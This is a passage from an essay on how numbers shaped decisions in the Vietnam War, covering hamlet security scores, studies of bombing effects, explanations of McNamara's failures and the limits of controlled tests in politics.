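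This example calculation uses two invented questions and invented likelihoods. The adviser reports that the Viet Cong did not attack that month and that the hamlet chief sleeps at home.

| Class | Points | Starting chance | Likelihood of "no attack" | Likelihood of "chief sleeps at home" | Chance after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20% | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 70% | 60% | 31% |
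| C | 3 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 9% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | Under 1% |

Weighting the points by the chances in the last column gives a score of 4.46, which the computer would round to 4. If the designers had estimated a slightly higher chance that a chief sleeps at home in an A hamlet (95 percent) and a slightly lower chance in a B hamlet (50 percent), the same two answers would give just over 4.50, which the computer would round to 5.

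The real likelihoods were guesses too. For at least one of the 19 groups, the designers sent a questionnaire to officers in the field, telling them they would help design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. The government kept the resulting tables secret, so an adviser could not work out which answers would give a hamlet a particular score.

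The computer combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time. It averaged each pair and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 became a 4. Dell and Querubin imagine a simpler system with only two scores to show how little could separate two hamlets.

| | Lower hamlet | Higher hamlet |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 4.7, rounded to 5 | 4.7, rounded to 5 |
| Second score | 4.49, rounded to 4 | 4.50, rounded to 5 |
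| Final score | 4 (B) | 5 (A) |

The two hamlets differ by a hundredth of a point on one score, far less than the error in any adviser's answers, but planners saw only the final grades, a B and an A.

The new scoring method did not convince everyone who used the results. According to Hunt in *New Directions*, the Nixon White House thought HES findings were vague and ambiguous, and realized that people were skeptical when the government cited HES scores as evidence of success.

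### Confounding and the cutoff

Robert Komer, who had run pacification in Vietnam, wrote in 1970 that the full use of HES "may have to be left to the academic community". Much of the data survived only because a lawsuit involving IBM required the computer tapes as evidence. Scholars have since used the data to study the war. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, for example, found that killings of civilians depended on how much control each side had over an area.

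Dell and Querubin, two economists, used the tapes to study whether bombing near villages in South Vietnam weakened the Viet Cong. Westmoreland had expected firepower to reduce the guerrillas' numbers and morale. Walt Rostow thought it would show peasants that the government would win, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that it would drive them into the cities, out of the Viet Cong's reach. Skeptics thought bombs would often miss the guerrillas and kill civilians, whose relatives would then join the Viet Cong.

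A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets cannot show whether bombing created more guerrillas, because planners sent aircraft to places where the insurgency was already growing. Those places might have had more guerrillas a year later even without the bombing. The earlier state of the insurgency is a confounder, since it affected both where the bombs fell and how many guerrillas were there afterward. A researcher can adjust for whatever the records contain, but a planner may also have acted on a rumor or an agent's report that nobody recorded.

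The rounding of HES scores made it possible to avoid the problem. Commanders planned most air strikes in South Vietnam in advance, and more than half of the strikes were not responses to fresh intelligence. Planners considered the HES score, enemy movements, friendly troop positions and the aims of the military region when they chose where to send aircraft each week. A hamlet that just missed an A looked worse to them than one that just earned it, although conditions in the two were almost the same.

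Regression discontinuity compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary cutoff. To use it here, Dell and Querubin needed the unrounded scores, which the computer had never printed or saved. They found the likelihood tables in uncataloged papers at Fort McNair in Washington, took the advisers' answers from the tapes, and ran the calculation again. Once rounded, the results matched every score on the tapes. They could then measure how far each hamlet had been from the nearest cutoff.

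The score visibly affected the bombing at three of the four cutoffs. The table shows the approximate chance that air or artillery fire hit near a hamlet in a given month.

| Cutoff | Hamlets just above | Hamlets just below | Share of the sample near this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| B and C | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| C and D | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| D and E | 55% | Nearly 75% | 3% |

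The comparison is fair only if hamlets just above and just below a cutoff were alike in every other way that mattered. Before they received their scores, the two groups had seen similar amounts of bombing, Viet Cong activity and government services, with no more differences than chance would produce. Nobody in the field knew the unrounded scores, so nobody could have pushed a hamlet over a cutoff on purpose. In 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but headquarters did not circulate them, a score just below a cutoff had no effect on later bombing. In the quarter after a score came out, American and South Vietnamese ground troops, naval patrols, village militias and development teams were no more active just below a cutoff than just above it. Any later difference between the two groups therefore most likely came from the air strikes, perhaps with some artillery fire, since advisers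 recorded the two together.

### What the bombing did

Scoring just below a cutoff increased the share of months with strikes, from then until the Americans withdrew, by 4.4 percentage points. The average share for the whole sample was 26 percent. Dell and Querubin divided the difference in each outcome at the cutoff by the difference in bombing to get the effect of one additional percentage point of bombing. They then multiplied by 26 to get the effect of going from no bombing to the average amount. Each point of bombing increased the chance that a village had a local guerrilla squad by 1.03 percentage points, so the average amount increased it by about 27 points.

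| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of going from no bombing to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a local guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organization is active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong extort money or goods from residents | 27% | +23 points |
| Armed Viet Cong are present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
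| Local government collects taxes regularly | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee are filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households take part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The result for guerrilla squads matters most because these squads consisted of people from the village, so more squads meant that more villagers had taken up arms. Regular Viet Cong units could move from one district to another, so finding more of them near a bombed hamlet might mean fewer somewhere else. Dell and Querubin also looked at neighboring hamlets and found little change, usually in the same direction as in the bombed hamlets.

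The figures count against all three arguments for bombing. The Viet Cong became stronger, local government became weaker, and the researchers found no statistically significant fall in the population of bombed hamlets. Economic damage was harder to detect and seemed to come later, so the researchers suspect that anger at the bombing brought in more recruits than poverty did, though their economic data were too poor to be sure.

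The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 49 points for guerrilla squads and a fall of roughly 2 to 47 points for tax collection. The estimates for attacks and civic groups are weaker and narrowly miss significance at the usual 5 percent level. All four estimates extrapolate from a 4.4-point difference in bombing to a 26-point one, assuming that each point of bombing does as much harm as the last.

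A small initial difference in score could last for years because the score and the bombing affected each other. A hamlet that just missed the higher score was more likely to be hit in the next quarter. The strikes made its security worse, its advisers reported this in their answers, and the computer gave it a lower score, which brought more bombing. Planners who looked at the records would have seen that insecure hamlets were being bombed, as intended, and that they remained insecure. They could easily have concluded that the hamlets needed still more bombing.

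### How far the result reaches

Simple comparisons of more and less heavily bombed hamlets gave estimates similar to those from the cutoffs. Confounding may have distorted the simple figures less than one would expect. Dell and Querubin suggest that two errors may have canceled out, because targeting troubled hamlets would exaggerate the estimated harm while mistakes in the bombing records would hide some of it. Or the bombing may have had different effects in the small group of hamlets where rounding affected how heavily they were bombed. An analyst in 1970 could not have known that the two sets of estimates would be so similar.

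The cutoffs show only what happened in hamlets that planners bombed because of the score. Planners would have bombed a valuable target whatever its score if they had good information about it, and those strikes might have done more good. The study leaves out hamlets under full Viet Cong control, about 3 percent of the monthly records, because nobody could collect answers there. It covers 1970 to 1972, when South Vietnam had already been bombed for years, and does not test whether Rolling Thunder put pressure on Hanoi.

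Most of the outcomes came from the same questionnaire as the scores. An adviser might have reported more Viet Cong to justify a strike, or fewer to show that it had worked. Dell and Querubin checked the results against other records. South Vietnamese interviewers had surveyed randomly chosen people in six hamlets per province each month, and residents of hamlets just below the cutoffs reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. Separate military records show more American attacks near bombed hamlets over the following years, as one would expect if security had worsened. South Vietnamese officials kept filling in the questionnaire for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect on security did not change detectably.

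Research on other wars has had mixed results. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya which found that villages that Russian troops shelled had fewer insurgent attacks afterward. The harm in South Vietnam may have depended on local conditions, such as how hard it was to tell guerrillas from farmers and how many people already saw the Americans as successors to the French.

### The Army–Marine boundary

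Dell and Querubin also compared regions under Marine and Army command, which did not depend on the scores. The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions until March 1970, and the Army commanded the next one to the south. Most Army commanders relied on search-and-destroy operations and heavy firepower. The Marines put more effort into stationing small units in villages, where they worked with local militia and helped build schools and clinics.

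The historian Austin Long studied several districts where Army units replaced a Marine division in 1967. The Army fired far more artillery than the Marines had, even on days without enemy contact, and it fired 88 percent of its rounds into areas where the enemy might be, without a specific target. Refugees left their homes at five times the previous rate.

For their own test, Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary between the two regions, which followed an older provincial border. The Viet Cong had attacked both sides about equally before the Marines arrived. Hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points less likely to have armed Viet Cong present and 48 points less likely to be attacked. They also had better schools and health care. But the Viet Cong's political organization was equally active on both sides, and the broadest measure of security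 was only ten points better on the Marine side, a difference that could be due to chance.

Estimates of 56 and 48 points are very large when the sample averages were 32 and 33 percent, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size. The two sides of the boundary also differed in more than their style of fighting. Maps from 1929 show more roads on the Marine side and possibly more military posts. Army officers usually spent six months of their year in a combat command, while Marine officers could stay for the whole year and learn more about the area. The two services' recruits had similar scores on the military's aptitude test, which rules out a difference in recruits' aptitude as the explanation.

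People in the Marines' region were also 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. This evidence is weaker, because the surveys covered only 13 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary, so Dell and Querubin had to include places up to 100 kilometers away, where many other things could differ. Even at face value, the boundary results compare one way of fighting with another, and they do not show that the Marines' way was better than staying out of the war.

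### Rewriting the scoring rules

If the scores led the Air Force to bomb the wrong places, a better formula might have reduced those errors. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) asked whether analysts could have found a better formula with the data available at the time, in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*. They used the answers from the last quarter of 1969 for 1,954 areas, 1,024 of which the Air Force had targeted, and three outcomes measured in January 1970, covering security, the economy and civic life.

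The researchers kept the questions and structure of HES and changed only the tables that combined the scores. In the original system, the computer merged the detailed scores into broader ones for subjects such as enemy forces and local government. It then merged those into military, political and socioeconomic scores, and merged these three into the final score. The researchers first changed only the last step and then, in a separate analysis, changed the tables at every step.

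A new rule might improve the average result but leave some hamlets worse off. To limit this danger, the researchers estimated, for each kind of hamlet, the risk that a new rule would do worse than the old one. They then searched for the rule with the best expected results among those that kept the average of these risks low.

In both analyses, the improved rules rated most areas as more secure than HES had, and gave less weight to military conditions and more to economic and political ones. Jia and colleagues concluded that the original system had rated security too low and given military factors too much weight. Some of the low ratings came from rounding down. Four scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4 average 4.75, but a computer that combines them in pairs and rounds down each time will produce a 4.

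Their conclusion depends heavily on extrapolation. HES gave the same score to any two hamlets with the same answers, so the researchers could not compare otherwise identical hamlets that had received different scores. They had to use a statistical model to estimate what would have happened under another rule. They also treat the last quarter of 1969 as the first in which commanders used the new scores, but Dell and Querubin describe 1969 as a trial period in which planners did not receive them. If Dell and Querubin are right, the scores cannot have caused any of the differences used to fit the model.

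Higher scores might not have reduced the total amount of bombing either. Corps commanders received a quota of sorties in advance and planned most strikes to fill it. If HES had rated more hamlets as secure and the quota had stayed the same, the planners would have had to send the aircraft somewhere else.

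## Too much analysis or too little: explanations of the failure

Critics of McNamara can point to the hamlet scores as the natural result of his methods, since a formula helped send aircraft against villages and the bombing made those villages less secure. His own analysts drew nearly the opposite lesson, complaining that hardly anyone had applied those methods to the war. Other writers put less of the blame on numbers and more on the habits of large organizations, or on presidents who knew the odds were poor and continued the war anyway.

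### The McNamara fallacy

Daniel Yankelovich, a pollster and market researcher, described the McNamara fallacy in an October 1971 speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York. The fallacy has four steps. A manager first measures whatever is easy to measure, which does no harm. He then disregards everything else or gives it an arbitrary number, which misleads him. Next he assumes that whatever he cannot easily measure is unimportant, which Yankelovich called "blindness". Finally he says that what he cannot easily measure does not exist, which Yankelovich called "suicide".

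Accounts differ on whether Yankelovich was thinking of Ford, marketing or the war. He named the McNamara fallacy at a conference on marketing strategy, while discussing a method of management whose strengths, he said, business and government had "justly celebrated". He warned that the method's weaknesses threatened many parts of American life, including marketing, and he reportedly also blamed it for the American failure in Vietnam. Medical writers now apply the name to cancer trials that measure how long a tumor stays in check instead of how long patients live, and machine-learning researchers apply it to judging models by benchmark scores alone.

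The best-known portrait of McNamara as a man misled by figures is in Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest*, which concludes that he was "a fool". In 1965 McNamara went to Danang, where a Marine colonel briefed him on the friendly forces, the enemy and the main problem. McNamara frowned, interrupted and repeated the account in numbers. The colonel took the hint and gave the rest of his briefing in percentages, so blatantly that a New York Times reporter, Jack Raymond, started laughing and walked out. When Raymond later told McNamara how hard things looked at Danang, McNamara wanted to talk about the colonel, whom he considered one of the finest officers he knew.

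The story shows that an officer could please McNamara by changing how he spoke. Such an officer might also be tempted to change what he reported, but the story is not evidence that this colonel did so or that McNamara formed a false picture of the war. By November of that year, McNamara was warning Johnson that even a much larger army was as likely as not to end up in a stand-off.

Halberstam's case is stronger for 1963, when he was reporting from Vietnam. On August 15 he wrote in the New York Times that the military situation had deteriorated seriously over the past year. The official reply from McNamara and the Joint Chiefs called the true picture "precisely the opposite" (Gelb and Betts, *The Irony of Vietnam*, 1979). In October the State Department's analysts also found a decline, and they turned out to be right. McNamara and the Chiefs protested to Dean Rusk, who apologized for his analysts.

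Washington had other kinds of information that year. In September Kennedy heard from two men just back from a four-day trip to Vietnam. Victor Krulak, a Marine general, reported that the war was being won, while Joseph Mendenhall, a diplomat, thought the civil administration might break down. "You two did visit the same country, didn't you?" Kennedy asked. Officials who trusted the favorable figures had heard the case against those figures.

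Yankelovich's steps describe McNamara better in some years than in others. In 1962 he was close to the last step, if the story about Lansdale's "x-factor" is accurate. By mid-1965 he was writing to Johnson about American endurance and the enemy's ability to hold out, which he clearly thought important even though he could measure neither. McNaughton took the second step when he put percentages on the American aims in Vietnam. The guesses behind the 1969 hamlet scores did more harm than McNaughton's percentages because planners who had not made those guesses used the results to help choose targets.

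In the dispute over enemy strength, more respect for numbers would have helped, so the case does not fit the McNamara fallacy. MACV's own officers had estimated the size of the Viet Cong militia, but the command left the estimate out because the total would have looked too high.

### Plenty of figures, little analysis

Enthoven and Smith wrote in *How Much Is Enough?* that "the problem was not too much analysis; it was too little." In a passage quoted by Time, they complained that no one had "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war". They were distinguishing analysis from collecting figures, which MACV did on an enormous scale. An analyst would have asked what the same troops or money could achieve if the command used them differently, as Enthoven had asked about the B-70.

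Such work could be difficult even in peacetime. According to Time, military and civilian planners took from 1961 to 1966 to agree on how to count the country's tactical aircraft. The original method counted only aircraft assigned to combat units and left out large reinforcements that were readily available.

Enthoven and Smith also explained why so few people analyzed the war, and *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (Komer, 1972) quotes their explanation at length. The commanders in Saigon were busy staving off defeat and then absorbing the American build-up. An officer who defended a different strategy from his commander's could expect a worse performance report. Most officers left after a year, and usually changed jobs during it, so they had little time to learn from the war. The command had no alternative to attrition, so it had no incentive to make calculations that might discredit that strategy.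 In Washington, the Joint Chiefs saw their role as supporting the commanders in the field. They had no analysis group until late 1967, and then they did not give it enough freedom to study basic questions. Johnson and his advisers wanted candid assessments but were unwilling to quarrel with the military to get them.

Komer thought this verdict "a little harsh", partly because Enthoven's own office had done excellent work. Field commanders largely ignored its findings, including the studies of who started firefights, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs complained formally to the Secretary of Defense at least twice about the office's work on Vietnam. But its analysis of attrition influenced the decisions in 1967 and 1968 to stop raising troop levels. Many organizations had also studied the bombing of the North, and Komer believed their studies contributed to the decision to suspend it.

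Enthoven and Smith's complaint that the war got too little analysis fits the bombing poorly. Analysts studied the bombing more closely than any other part of the war, yet Johnson widened it in 1967, a year after the JASON scientists' discouraging report. The complaint fits the troop decisions of 1965 much better, because nobody had estimated how many losses would make Hanoi give up.

Enthoven's office worked out a rough budget for the war by purpose, as PPBS did for the rest of the department. In fiscal year 1968, bombing and offensive operations cost almost $14 billion, while pacification and related programs received $850 million, about a sixteenth as much. Komer believed that attention to such figures would have led to a more balanced and effective effort at lower cost.

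The totals do not prove this. Enthoven's own rule was to ask what the next dollar would buy, and another billion dollars for pacification might have bought very little. Most of it would have gone through South Vietnamese governments that, Komer wrote, had "frittered away" much of what the United States gave them.

Enthoven and Smith had a professional interest in concluding that the war needed more of the analysis they did. They also did not adequately explain why McNamara failed to insist on the studies they wanted, which he could have done, since he had created their office and knew its methods better than any other senior official. They did not blame him explicitly, and the reviewer for Time found no satisfactory answer in their book. The reviewer suggested that McNamara may have been too human to resist the political inertia around him, or that no one person could master both modern war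 and modern politics.

### What the organizations were built to do

Robert Komer attributed the failure to the organizations that fought the war. In a report for RAND, he argues that American officials understood the insurgency better than their critics realized and that counterinsurgency was prominent in their stated policy from 1955. But the agencies mostly did what they already knew how to do. The Army had trained and equipped itself to fight the Soviet Union in central Europe. It built a South Vietnamese army on the same model, and when that army buckled, it fought the same kind of war itself. The Air Force and Navy preferred expensive F-4 Phantom jets to propeller-driven A-1s because using Phantoms got them more Phantoms. In the summer of 1965, the civilian aid mission's office for rural affairs had just over a hundred people, about one for every 250 Americans in South Vietnam.

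The organizations also lost what their members learned. Most Americans left after twelve months, when they had barely mastered their jobs. John Vann, one of the best-known American advisers, said that the United States did not have twelve years' experience in Vietnam but "one year's experience twelve times over". When an American Army historian visited the French military attaché in Saigon in 1963, he heard that he was the first American to do so, although the French had fought the same enemy for eight years.

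An organization could also prefer the evidence that made it look successful. The Air Force had accurate photographs of bomb damage, but Gelb and Betts write that it consistently gave more weight to pilots' reports, which contained errors and counted some results twice. They quote a bitter Air Force intelligence officer who said the bombing of the North was the service's only real show in the war. A colonel who told his general that a strike had failed was criticizing both the general's order and his own work, and one unfavorable evaluation could hold up his promotion for years.

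Komer found that nobody below the president was in charge of the whole war. McNamara raised the problem more often than any other senior official. He supported a task force led by the Pentagon in 1961, greater powers for the ambassador in 1964, a combined American and South Vietnamese command in 1965, and a single organization for pacification in 1966. He apparently did not push most of these ideas very hard, and only the last led to a major change, in 1967.

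This helps explain why McNamara, who could cancel the B-70 over the Air Force's objections, did not redirect the war. He could decide what the services bought through his control of the Pentagon's budget. In Vietnam, Washington set the number of troops and restricted operations outside the South, but it let MACV fight the ground war as it wished. Enthoven and Smith therefore thought Washington had managed the war too little, while the Joint Chiefs, who watched Johnson and a few advisers choose bombing targets over lunch, thought it had managed the war too much. Both complaints have some merit, because Enthoven and Smith were mainly describing the ground war in the South and the Chiefs the air war in the North.

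Komer had run pacification in Vietnam, and he admitted that his view was bound to be "somewhat parochial". He argued that pacification had not failed before 1967 because nobody had tried it on a large scale, but conceded that nobody could know whether an earlier effort would have worked. Some evidence for his general theory that organizations fight according to their habits comes from the boundary between the Marines and the Army, where the two services fought the same enemy differently.

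The theory explains less about the estimates of enemy strength. Komer blamed poor intelligence largely on staffs that concentrated on the enemy's regular units because those were familiar. That focus would explain why MACV kept an old, unexamined figure for the irregulars. By September 1967, however, MACV had better figures, and Komer himself opposed a higher total for political reasons that had little to do with organizational routine.

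### Leaders who knew the odds

Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon Papers study, later wrote a history of the decisions on Vietnam with the political scientist Richard Betts. They argue that the presidents could see where their steps were leading, and they reject the popular idea that the United States stumbled into the war. The historian Arthur Schlesinger had defended that idea in 1967, when he called Vietnam "a triumph of the politics of inadvertence", the result of many small steps that each seemed likely to be the last.

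In their account, every president from Truman to Johnson believed that losing Vietnam to communism would do unacceptable damage abroad and at home. Each also ruled out the measures that might have won the war, such as invading North Vietnam, because they risked war with China or the Soviet Union. Most senior officials knew that the remaining options offered a stalemate, but they chose to persevere and hoped that Hanoi would eventually relent. The book's subtitle, *The System Worked*, is literal as well as ironic, because the American government set out to prevent a communist victory and did so until Congress reduced aid to Saigon in 1974 and 1975.

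Domestic politics pressed presidents both to stay in Vietnam and to limit the war. Gelb and Betts quote two rules that Daniel Ellsberg thought presidents followed: they must not lose the rest of Vietnam before the next election, and they must not send ground troops to fight in Asia. By 1965 Johnson could no longer obey both. He increased the effort gradually because he feared that a demand for full mobilization would force a choice between winning and leaving. Meanwhile, he offered escalation to the right and occasional peace proposals to the left.

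The timing of the decisions supports this explanation. Gelb and Betts find that the main troop increases came in periods of deep pessimism, when officials were trying to prevent a defeat. If false optimism had caused the escalation, presidents would have sent more troops when the reports were good. In 1963, when the figures looked best, McNamara was planning to bring the troops home.

They do, however, conclude that data "generally made Americans unduly optimistic", and they identify only four optimistic periods between 1953 and 1968. Two, 1962 to early 1963 and late 1967, fell during McNamara's time at the Pentagon. The first coincided with the inflated hamlet counts. During the second, Westmoreland was telling the public that the enemy was losing, and MACV was reporting a lower total for enemy strength. Favorable figures helped officials believe that the existing policy was working, even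 if the figures did not cause the decisions to send more troops.

Leaders can know that their odds are poor and still misjudge how poor they are, which weakens the argument. Persevering made sense only if Hanoi might relent under a level of pressure that the United States could apply and sustain, and nobody had estimated that level. Political fears explain why Johnson accepted a gamble, but better analysis might have shown him that the odds were worse than he thought. As Gelb and Betts acknowledge, officials also filled their forecasts with qualifications, so a historian can find a warning in the documents before almost any failure.

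H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian, is harsher in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), which covers the decisions up to July 1965. Gelb and Betts describe a government that weighed its options and a Congress and public that largely shared its goal. McMaster argues that Johnson and McNamara misled Congress and the public about where the policy was leading, mainly to protect Johnson's election campaign and domestic program. In his account, the Joint Chiefs doubted that gradual pressure would work, but they were divided by service rivalries and did not say so forcefully. If he is right, better figures would have done little good, because the people who received them kept quiet.

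The Pentagon's budgets support McMaster's account of the deception. They assumed that the war would end by June, and the department did not accept until 1968 that it might go on indefinitely and give Congress the full expected cost. Basha i Novosejt writes that McNamara had hidden the expense by drawing down troops and resources elsewhere in the world. He kept the largest item out of view even though he had introduced PPBS, which was supposed to show the cost of a policy several years ahead.

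Basha i Novosejt is less convinced that the Chiefs could have offered a better strategy if McNamara had listened to them. She credits McMaster himself with showing that they may not have been able to. Their proposals often left out the economic consequences and the effect on America's standing abroad.

### McNamara's explanation and his biographers

McNamara gave his own explanation in a 1995 memoir written with VanDeMark, which lists eleven reasons for the outcome and six occasions when the United States could have withdrawn. In an extract reproduced by Alpha History, he wrote that the country should have left in late 1963, after Diem's death, or in late 1964 or early 1965, when South Vietnam was visibly weakening. He thought he and his colleagues had misjudged their adversaries' intentions and exaggerated the danger to the United States.

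McNamara came close to agreeing with Enthoven and Smith about analysis. In *The Lessons of Vietnam*, a newspaper extract from his memoir, McNamara (1995) regretted that Johnson's government had never debated its objectives and the costs of the alternatives as thoroughly as Kennedy's advisers had during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He blamed weak organization and the many other problems officials had to deal with. Komer had also criticized the organization, but he believed that Johnson and his top advisers probably spent more time on the war than a better structure would have required.

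McNamara denied being obsessed with numbers. He agreed that nobody could quantify honor or beauty, but McNamara and VanDeMark insist that he tried to monitor progress in order to win the war at the least risk to American troops. His more careful critics did not accuse him of this obsession. Enthoven objected to the use of casualty figures because the enemy largely controlled its own losses, and he used counts of those losses to support his objection.

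An editorial about the memoir in Air & Space Forces Magazine accused McNamara of trying to keep any blame for himself and his friends "nominal". The withdrawal dates he suggested in the memoir depend on hindsight. In late 1963 he was carrying out a gradual withdrawal that assumed the war would go well, and in July 1965 he recommended sending about 100,000 more troops.

Private records from the time show more doubt than McNamara's recommendations do. Basha i Novosejt takes the title of her book from a remark McNamara made to McNaughton, who recorded it in his diary, "But the mistakes I made are not the ones they say I made." McNaughton understood him to mean that the United States should never have taken on a combat role. McNamara also told the journalist Stewart Alsop that his mistakes had been ones of omission. McNaughton replied that one of the greatest was to keep recommending more troops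 to gain bargaining strength while the government took no steps to bargain.

McNaughton died in a plane crash in July 1967, so his diary was not influenced by hindsight about the defeat. This makes it better evidence than an oral history in which McNamara later said he had probably never believed in a conventional military victory. McNamara may have privately doubted even his confident public statements of 1962, but his doubts are much better documented from late 1965 onward.

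Basha i Novosejt attributes McNamara's silence to an exaggerated idea of loyalty. McNamara considered public dissent almost heresy. He had plenty of critical advice, including long exchanges with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the British counterinsurgency expert Robert Thompson. He later drew on the work of Bernard Fall, a scholar who criticized the bombing.

In May 1967, McNamara warned Johnson in a draft memorandum that a larger war could become a national disaster. In July, he spoke publicly of "dramatic" political progress in South Vietnam. Gelb and Betts think officials' public and private optimism usually increased and decreased together, but McNamara's public and private assessments in 1967 are hard to reconcile.

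Philip and William Taubman's biography, *McNamara at War* (2025), also emphasizes his character, portraying a man torn between guilt and loyalty who could not admit in time that his thinking about Vietnam was flawed. If McNamara and the sources Basha i Novosejt uses are right about his doubts, misleading figures cannot explain why he stayed in office and kept recommending more troops after 1965. But a biography of McNamara can explain only part of the failure, since Johnson made the decisions and the more optimistic Westmoreland ran the ground war.

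### The explanations compared

The table rates how well each explanation fits the six uses of numbers. The ratings are matters of judgment.

| Case | Numbers blinded officials | Too little analysis | Organizational habits | Political choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reports, 1962–63 | Good: McNamara trusted the favorable totals | Good: few people checked the reports | Good: officials reported on their own performance | Partial: the withdrawal plan also served budget aims |
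| Troop forecasts, 1965–67 | Poor: McNamara saw the risk of a stand-off | Good: nobody had estimated Hanoi's breaking point | Partial: the Army fought the kind of war it knew | Good: Johnson accepted poor odds to avoid defeat |
| Body count | Good for field commanders, poor for McNamara by 1967 | Partial: analysts did the work, but MACV made little use of it | Good: careers depended on the count | Partial: Johnson ruled out an invasion of the North |
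| Enemy strength, 1967 | Poor: MACV rejected an unwelcome number | Poor: the CIA had done the analysis | Partial: MACV defended its earlier figures | Good: officials feared the public reaction |
| Bombing of the North | Partial: reports stressed damage over effects | Poor after 1965: analysts studied it closely | Good: the services promoted their own air campaigns | Good: Johnson chose a middle course |
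| Hamlet scores | Good after 1969: the scores influenced air strikes | Good: no one at the time tested what the strikes did | Good: planners had sorties to use up | Poor: little sign that politics shaped the scores |

The explanation from organizational habits fits every case at least partly, but it is difficult to prove wrong because it is broad enough to cover exaggerated reports, unsuitable tactics and loyalty to a superior. It is most convincing where a specific incentive produced a specific distortion, as when officers who needed a high body count for promotion supplied the count themselves.

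Numbers did the most direct damage where they guided military action. Units were rewarded for high body counts, and low hamlet scores led to more bombing. These cases best support Yankelovich's warning, although McNamara was not the main person misled in either. Field commanders pursued high body counts after he had begun to doubt attrition, and the computed hamlet scores came into use after he had left the Pentagon.

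The lack of analysis was partly a political choice. By Enthoven and Smith's own account, Johnson's advisers could have demanded a searching study of the war but did not want the conflict it would cause with the generals. A study that questioned the whole strategy would also have forced them to consider the defeat they were trying to avoid.

Analysis had more influence on smaller questions, such as how many troops to send. In 1967 Enthoven's figures strengthened McNamara's case against Westmoreland's request for 200,000 more men, and Johnson sent far fewer. Nobody had asked Enthoven to compare sending more troops with leaving Vietnam.

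## What limits the scientific method in political decisions

If someone had asked Enthoven to compare sending more troops with leaving Vietnam, his staff could have estimated costs and stated their assumptions, but they could not have tested both choices. A doctor can test a drug by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others. A president cannot do this with a war, because once he chooses a course he never sees what the alternative would have done. Some of the failures in Vietnam came from this problem, which no amount of skill could have removed, and others came from bad practice.

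### What a controlled test needs

A controlled test compares cases that receive a treatment with cases that do not. It isolates the treatment's effect if the two groups are alike in every other way that matters and the experimenter changes nothing else. To act on the result, people also need the treatment to keep having the same effect, and they need some agreement about which outcomes are good.

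Random assignment tends to make groups similar, even in traits the researcher does not know about. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 200 villages into two equal groups, and half of all the villages have some hidden trait, such as an old quarrel with the Viet Cong. About two-thirds of the time, the share of villages with that trait will differ between the groups by no more than about 7 percentage points. With only 20 villages, that limit rises to about 22 points, which is enough to hide a real effect or imitate one. Random assignment therefore requires many cases, but major decisions in war and diplomacy are made one at a time.

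Sometimes running the test would be a disaster. RAND's 1968 textbook, edited by Quade and Boucher, considers how analysts might learn what the Soviet Union would do if an American missile hit Moscow. Launching one would answer the question, perhaps at little financial cost, but no sane government would accept the other consequences.

### Too many factors and too few wars

Six conditions might decide whether a government defeats an insurgency: the insurgents have a refuge across a border, a foreign power supplies them, foreign troops fight for the government, the terrain hides guerrillas, most peasants own land, and the government is reasonably honest. If each condition is either true or false, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations.

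To learn what foreign troops contribute, an analyst would like to compare pairs of wars that differ in the presence of foreign troops but match on the other five factors. If 20 wars fell at random among the 64 combinations, he could expect to find about three such pairs. Luck also affects the outcome of a war, so three pairs would tell him little. With ten factors there are 1,024 combinations, and he would probably find no such pair.

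The Pentagon's historians compared McNamara's 1965 deadline with the much longer campaigns in Malaya and the Philippines. The comparison gave good reason to doubt a three-year plan, but those two wars could not show how the war in Vietnam would end.

The factors also affect one another. Kott and Skarin (2016), in *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency*, drew a simple diagram of the Irish war of independence against Britain, and even in that diagram insurgent attacks influenced the number of insurgents by five paths. For example, attacks led the British to tighten security, which put some insurgents in prison but also angered the population and produced new recruits. An analyst can get the direction of every arrow right and still not know whether the number of insurgents will rise or fall.

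American officials had the same trouble in 2007, when they debated sending a "surge" of extra troops to Iraq. According to Kott and Skarin, the two sides probably agreed that more troops would protect some Iraqis, anger others, and give the Iraqi government more time but also an excuse to rely on the Americans. They disagreed about the size of each effect. Most senior commanders expected the surge to do more harm than good. President George W. Bush ordered it anyway, and the insurgency had weakened greatly by the middle of 2008. People still disagree about whether the surge caused this, because several other things changed in the same months.

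A statistician can partly solve this problem by assuming that each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others. That reduces the numbers to estimate from 64 to seven, a starting point and one effect for each factor, and twenty wars might be enough to give rough values. But the assumption implies that a refuge across the border helps insurgents equally in a jungle and on a plain, or against an honest government and a corrupt one. The five paths in the Irish diagram make that hard to believe.

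Studying smaller cases is usually better. There was only one Vietnam War, but it involved thousands of hamlets, and Dell and Querubin could compare some that differed in little except a rounded score. This comparison let them answer a smaller question, how bombing affected the area near a hamlet, but not whether the United States could have won.

### Opponents who adapt

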